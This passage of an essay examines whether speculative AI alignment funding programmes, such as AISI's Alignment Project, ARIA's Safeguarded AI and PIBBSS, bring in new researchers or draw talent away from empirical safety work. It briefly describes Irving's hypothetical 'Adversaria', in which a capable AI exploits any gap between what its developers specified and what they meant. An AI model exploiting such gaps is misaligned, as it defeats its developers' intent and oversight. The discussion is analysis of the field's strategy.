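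A theorist from a distant area who gets full marks for research, mathematics and soft skills, but none for either kind of engineering, would score 52 out of 100. Learning to program perfectly would raise her score to 80, still 20 points below an equally able applicant with directly relevant experience. If she then did enough work in an adjacent area for MATS to reclassify her, her score would rise to 92.5. For a theorist who can already program, a project that combines theory with experiments may therefore be more useful than another programming course.

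## Whether speculative programmes bring in people the field would not have had

Under MATS's scoring, an able theorist from a distant field ranks well behind an applicant with machine-learning experience. A programme built around mathematics or economics can admit that theorist without such experience. Defenders of speculative research can therefore argue not only that theorists would make poor experimenters, but also that long-shot programmes attract people who would otherwise never have worked on AI safety. Recruiting such a person takes nobody away from an empirical team, and the field gains whatever she produces.

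The argument depends on whether the programme changes what people do. A logician who has spent ten years on a theory of randomised programs can describe the same theory as a foundation for safe AI, win a grant and carry on as before. The field appears to have one more researcher, but the research would have existed anyway. A programme adds someone only if she would not have worked on safety without it and her work now differs from what she would otherwise have done. Relabelled work can still be useful, for example if safety researchers hear of it for the first time, but counting the logician as a new researcher overstates what the funder has bought.

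### The Alignment Project

Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist of the UK government's AISI, argued for recruiting outsiders in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. Irving estimates that all alignment research so far amounts to a few thousand person-years, most of it on a handful of approaches. He argues that in theoretical computer science, a single idea has sometimes turned a hopeless problem into an easy one. Public-key cryptography, for example, rests largely on the realisation that some mathematical operations are easy to perform and hard to reverse. He thinks a new approach is more likely to transform alignment than it would be to transform a mature field, because researchers have tried so few. Complexity theorists (who study how much computation a problem requires), economists or cognitive scientists might see structure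 that others have missed.

Irving doesn't claim to know what kind of problem alignment is, and describes two extremes. In "Adversaria", a capable AI finds and exploits any gap between what its developers specified and what they meant, so one weak point in the defences can be fatal. In "Basinland", training that starts close enough to good behaviour moves the model the rest of the way, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one. He would also count proof that alignment is fundamentally hard as useful, since governments and companies could act on it.

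The cryptography example shows that newcomers from another discipline can make such breakthroughs, but not how often they do. Hill and colleagues' citation data suggest that newcomers rarely write the most influential papers, although they have less to catch up on in a young field. Irving acknowledges that alignment's fuzzy core concepts are an obstacle, because scientists from mature fields want well-posed problems. He proposes writing the problems in the language of each discipline, which only someone who knows both alignment and that discipline can do.

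AISI and its partners put this idea into practice with the Alignment Project, a fund they launched in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The fund had £27 million by then, or about £450,000 per project.

Many academics will evidently propose alignment research if offered funding. The announcement doesn't give the number of winners who were new to the subject, but those whose backgrounds are easy to establish include both economists and people already working in AI. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect behaviour. Among other things, they will examine how developers could influence an AI system by choosing what it remembers and forgets. *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026),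 from the Toulouse School of Economics, names two more economists, Smolin and Piotr Dworczak. Another grant went to LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to build safe AI. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports awards to Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, who already held national research chairs in AI.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are harder to classify. Their project uses an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training) that Silverstein had already developed with a colleague. The optimiser's behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which may make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce. The grant pays for larger tests, including tests of whether this predictability helps to steer training towards aligned models. The optimiser would have existed without AISI, but the alignment tests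 might not have been run. Those tests are experiments on neural networks, so here a fund for unusual ideas has also added to empirical safety work.

The cost per newcomer depends heavily on how many newcomers the programme funded. Suppose 30 of the 60 projects went to people who would have worked on safety anyway, 15 to relabelled work and 15 to newcomers. For a funder who cared only about enlarging the field, the cost would then be £1.8 million per newcomer's project. If 45 had gone to newcomers, it would be £600,000. AISI could narrow this range by finding out what the 41 shortlisted applicants it did not fund are working on now.

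### The mathematicians of Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme recruited heavily from category theory, a small branch of abstract mathematics about how structures relate to each other and combine. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted to use it to describe complicated systems precisely enough for a computer to check proofs about them. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) reported that 50 category theorists and software engineers had gathered in Bristol to work on this. He had chosen not to join them, but found it remarkable how many of the UK's applied category theorists were involved.

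Baez also gives the best account of what else they might have done. Earlier that year, in *Category Theorists in AI*, he wrote that applied category theorists were flocking to AI "because that's where the money is". Symbolica, a start-up looking for an alternative to current deep learning, raised $32 million and hired several of them, then fired some after disagreements over its direction. Baez lists Neil Ghani both as a Symbolica recruit and as a member of staff at Glaive, a non-profit laboratory in Glasgow that ARIA supports. So ARIA was competing for at least some of its researchers with companies that build AI rather than with empirical safety teams. Baez was glad that ARIA was paying category theorists to work on safety instead of capabilities. He pointed out that they could also stay out of AI altogether, and was himself developing mathematics for software that models epidemics.

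It is less clear how much the grants changed their research. Matteo Capucci, one of the grantees, told Baez that much of the work consisted of "putting together already existing things", and that the novelty was mostly in doing it all at once. Some of the mathematics drew on methods that Baez's team uses for epidemics. David Corfield, a philosopher with a grant, said he had finally started work on an idea from several years earlier about the forms of inference that Charles Peirce described. That sounds like existing work under a new label, though Corfield also said he was learning all kinds of things from the other grantees. Three young category theorists from the Topos Institute in Berkeley made a bigger change by moving to Britain for the programme.

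Work on AI safety may not be work on alignment. In *AI Alignment from a Category-Theoretic Point of View*, a 2026 forum discussion, Baez said that most people working on both AI safety and category theory were in Safeguarded AI, but that the programme was not exactly about alignment. Its researchers are developing ways to tell an AI precisely what to do and check that it has done it.

ARIA changed the plan in late 2025. Originally, mathematicians would build the tools, a machine-learning team would train AI systems to use them, and other teams would apply the results to areas like supply chains and power grids. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* (2025) offered a single £18 million grant for all the machine-learning work. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected.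 He now thought ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for, and that he would probably have rejected every bid. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition immediately, he agreed.

Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann in spring 2026, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, published that May, says the £18 million went to the mathematical tools instead. Her second reason for the new direction is that countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA also dropped a planned round of grants for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*.

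The mathematicians' role changed as well. Dalrymple had intended to combine many teams' formal languages into one, which would have been a huge job. *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on Baez's blog Azimuth, reports that only a few teams remained in the main project and the others could do whatever they wanted. The remaining teams would write software, develop a general theory of how systems combine, and build example applications.

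ARIA's decision is close to a natural experiment on fungibility. ARIA acted because AI had advanced quickly, not because the mathematicians had failed or wanted to leave, so we should be able to learn something about mathematicians in general from what they do next. But most of them seem to have kept their funding. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, of which 15 are active and seven are closed, and some of the seven may simply have finished. A mathematician who has a grant and no instructions has little reason to apply to an empirical team.

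The moves on record stay within mathematics or software based on it. Capucci joined two Topos researchers and others in writing up the general theory, in a document of about 300 pages due in September 2026. Amar Hadzihasanovic was to help build the software, and Jade Master was to build one of the examples. In December 2025, Baez commented on Choudhury's post advertising doctoral places at the University of Strathclyde (*Funded PhD positions in MSP Strathclyde, UK*) that Master and two colleagues seemed to have left the group, essentially to work on AI. Master's work had become more practical, but it was not research on how existing models behave.

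Dalrymple himself made a much larger move. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he said that his original plan had required countries to coordinate on a safe way of using AI, which he no longer thought feasible. He had also become far more optimistic about the models, because some that he tested for signs of wisdom in 2025 gave answers that impressed him, after he had tested each new one since GPT-2. His estimate of the risk of catastrophe fell from over 70 per cent in 2022 to under 5 per cent. He now wants developers to train models to become wise, and encourages people to look for evidence in long, curious conversations with them. He says he cannot transfer his own evidence to anyone else, so his new agenda is also speculative, even though he now works with existing models.

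The change of plan probably reduced how much talent Safeguarded AI could take from empirical work. The £18 million team would have needed machine-learning researchers, whom empirical safety teams also want. At £400,000 per researcher per year, the grant would have paid for 45 researcher-years. ARIA's money now goes to mathematicians and to engineers who write verification software. The engineers could still move to other work fairly easily, and the programme needs more of them as it moves from theory to usable tools. The Topos Institute's *Principal Research Engineer* advertisement for its ARIA-backed British branch describes plans for a world-leading team of software engineers.

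### Fellowships for outsiders

PIBBSS, the fellowship for researchers from other disciplines, works on a smaller scale but follows people more closely. Ryan Kidd of MATS gave it $25,000 in 2024 and explained his reasons in *Why I funded PIBBSS*. He thought some of the research it supports had a low chance of succeeding but could be critical if alignment proved much harder than he expected. AI companies and MATS already covered a lot of applied work, so PIBBSS was filling a gap.

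Kidd also wanted more Connectors, the researchers who link theory to experiments. He thought a programme to train them should ideally last 12 to 24 months. MATS is much shorter, even with its optional four-month extension, and chooses fellows to suit its mentors rather than for their own research ideas. PIBBSS, by contrast, had a decent record of helping experienced academics from outside computer science apply their skills to AI safety.

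He gave three examples. Gabriel Weil works on how liability law could make AI companies pay for the harm they cause, and Martín Soto works on decision theory. Adam Shai, who trained as a neuroscientist, studies what happens inside neural networks using computational mechanics, a theory of prediction from physics. Shai's case is the most relevant to the charge against speculative research, because empirical safety work may have gained a researcher that an ordinary machine-learning programme would not have recruited. Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, was also proud of its support for Shai's agenda, but noted that his ideas were already relatively mature.

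Kidd's main worry was that PIBBSS might turn to mainstream interpretability and give up its "weird ideas". Ammann answered that she had not been entirely happy with its research after the first two years. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because the theorists did not have to make them concrete for an experiment. She wanted 10 to 15 per cent of fellows to work on machine-learning experiments, and would have worried if more than 20 per cent did.

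More experiments would make the fellows more useful to empirical teams. But the more closely PIBBSS resembles MATS, the more likely it is that its fellows would have entered the field anyway. A PIBBSS mentor who researches interpretability argued that the programme still reaches different people even within interpretability, because it accepts some whom MATS might reject. If so, PIBBSS can bring more people into the field without supporting only speculative research. Kidd conceded that his donation made little difference, since PIBBSS already had a large budget.

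There is little sign that many other neuroscientists have followed Shai into the field. The 2024 roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* proposes ways for neuroscience to contribute, but it doesn't show that anyone has changed field to pursue them. AISI's Alignment Project has Marcelo Mattar, a professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, as an adviser, and some of its grants are in cognitive science. Arb Research estimated that one to five people were working on brain-inspired safety at the end of 2025, which suggests that few had arrived by then, though the estimate would not count neuroscientists who, like Shai, had moved into interpretability.

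A more striking case is Daniel Murfet, a pure mathematician who gave up a tenured post to become head of research at Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. This theory uses geometry to explain how neural networks learn, and Timaeus has applied it to models with billions of parameters. Tenure makes senior mathematicians unlikely to move, but Murfet moved to an agenda where he could use his mathematics. That work has since brought him much closer to experiments than he would probably have come by seeking a junior post on an empirical team, because no such team would have had an obvious reason to hire him.

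### What newcomers need from the people already there

Even if an economist or a category theorist takes no job from an empirical researcher, they may still use up the time of experienced people, who are in short supply. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gave each shortlisted applicant four weeks to finish the application with help from a research sponsor. AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers grant-holders an alignment expert to discuss ideas with throughout the project.

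If an expert spends half a day a fortnight on each of the 60 projects, that comes to 780 days a year, or about three and a half full-time researchers. By the earlier estimate, someone who can manage experimenters is worth 2.5 to 5 of them, so this guidance could take the equivalent of 9 to 18 experimenters from empirical work, even if none of the newcomers would have run an experiment themselves. With only 15 real newcomers among the grant-holders, the field might gain very little.

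That is close to a worst case, since it assumes every adviser would otherwise have been managing experiments and nobody could have replaced them. Much of AISI's alignment team specialised in theory, so its members' advice probably took far less away from empirical work. A programme that relied on senior engineers from AI companies would take away much more.

Several members of that team left in 2026 to start Resolution with Murfet and others from Timaeus. Irving leads the organisation, which launched as Sequent (the name in Nguyen and Barnett's list). In *Resolution*, he and his co-founders say they want 40 to 80 staff within two years, to work on a range of long shots that combine theory with experiments. That would be several times the 14 people McAleese counted in speculative work, although many of the new staff would probably be engineers or experimenters.

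Resolution is not designed to bring new people into the field. Its founders plan to hire experienced researchers and do not currently intend to take on anyone who needs substantial mentoring. They acknowledge that other new organisations are already short of experienced people and that their own hiring may make the shortage worse. They hope to offset this by working with groups that focus on training.

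The charge also applies best to people like Irving. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and led teams that built DeepMind's first large language models, so he could clearly run an empirical safety team. When he left DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies, a view he calls "a bad take" in *Reflections on AISI*. He now thinks the companies' safety teams pursue a narrow range of strategies that may not be enough. He is therefore rejecting the second premise, that an extra person adds more in ordinary empirical work, rather than claiming that he would be bad at such work.

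Newcomers also have to stay in the field to enlarge it for long. When AISI announced its grants in early 2026, it said the next round would open that summer. It later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Safeguarded AI is due to end in 2027. An economist with a permanent chair can write a paper or two and return to economics when her grant runs out. It is too early to know how many newcomers will leave, since most of the Alignment Project's grants began only in 2026.

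Unusual research doesn't automatically attract outsiders either. Agent foundations had been MIRI's main subject for years when Dewey judged that it was doing little to bring in AI researchers, and McAleese found only eight people working on it in 2025. The Alignment Project received hundreds of applications, but it offered up to £1 million, computing power and a choice of problems from many disciplines. The applications are therefore better evidence that this way of recruiting attracts outsiders than that speculative research in general does.

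### Mathematicians with fewer places to go

The argument that speculative programmes enlarge the pool of researchers assumes that outsiders would otherwise stay in their own fields. That may be becoming less likely for mathematicians. Tsimerman worried that his graduate students would have no career to enter, and some senior mathematicians are leaving for AI companies. These few cases don't show how many mathematicians will leave academia, or where most of them would go.

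The availability of academic jobs can affect both how much empirical safety work a speculative programme displaces and how much capabilities work it prevents. Suppose a young mathematician considering such a programme would otherwise have a 60 per cent chance of staying in academic mathematics, a 10 per cent chance of doing empirical safety work, a 20 per cent chance of working on AI capabilities, and a 10 per cent chance of doing something unrelated, such as finance. If academic jobs disappeared and her other options kept the same proportions, her chance of doing empirical safety work would rise to 25 per cent and her chance of working on capabilities to 50 per cent. The programme would then take two and a half times as much work away from empirical safety as before, but it would also prevent two and a half times as much capabilities work.

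The proportions probably won't stay the same. AI companies pay well and already recruit mathematicians, while empirical safety teams are short of supervisors and have little room for junior researchers without machine learning experience. A mathematician who lost the prospect of an academic job would be more available for empirical safety work, but she would still need a team to hire her.

Speculative programmes require less retraining, so she is more likely to be qualified for one, but they have few places for her at present. ARC is small, Resolution wants experienced people, the Alignment Project is closed to new applications, and, according to Ammann's plan, the theory and tools side of Safeguarded AI has no more money to allocate. The Fields Institute's two-year posts are among the exceptions.

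For now, most mathematicians who leave academia will probably do neither kind of safety research. If academic careers become scarcer, a funder could change that more cheaply, because a two-year post would face less competition. Resolution's founders have asked for ideas about such posts for younger researchers with their own agendas. If a post included regular work with an experimental team, the mathematician could find out whether she was good at experiments before she had to choose.
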